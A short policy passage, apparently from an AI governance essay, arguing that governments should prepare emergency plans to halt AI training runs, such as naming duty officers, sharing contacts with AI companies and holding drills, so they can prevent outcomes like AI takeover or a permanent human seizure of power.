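Resilience alone is not enough against outcomes that people cannot recover from, such as an AI takeover or a permanent seizure of power by humans. Governments that think such an outcome plausible also need ways to prevent it, including thresholds, inspections and the power to halt development.

That power depends on an emergency plan too. Officials who want to halt a training run need a warning that reaches them, the legal authority to act, and a company that can carry out the order. The American guidance took 15 months to write, so they could not expect to create all this after AI progress had begun to accelerate. But within weeks, a government can name a duty officer, exchange emergency contacts with the leading AI companies and hold a first drill. These steps would waste little money or effort if AI progress turned out to be slow.
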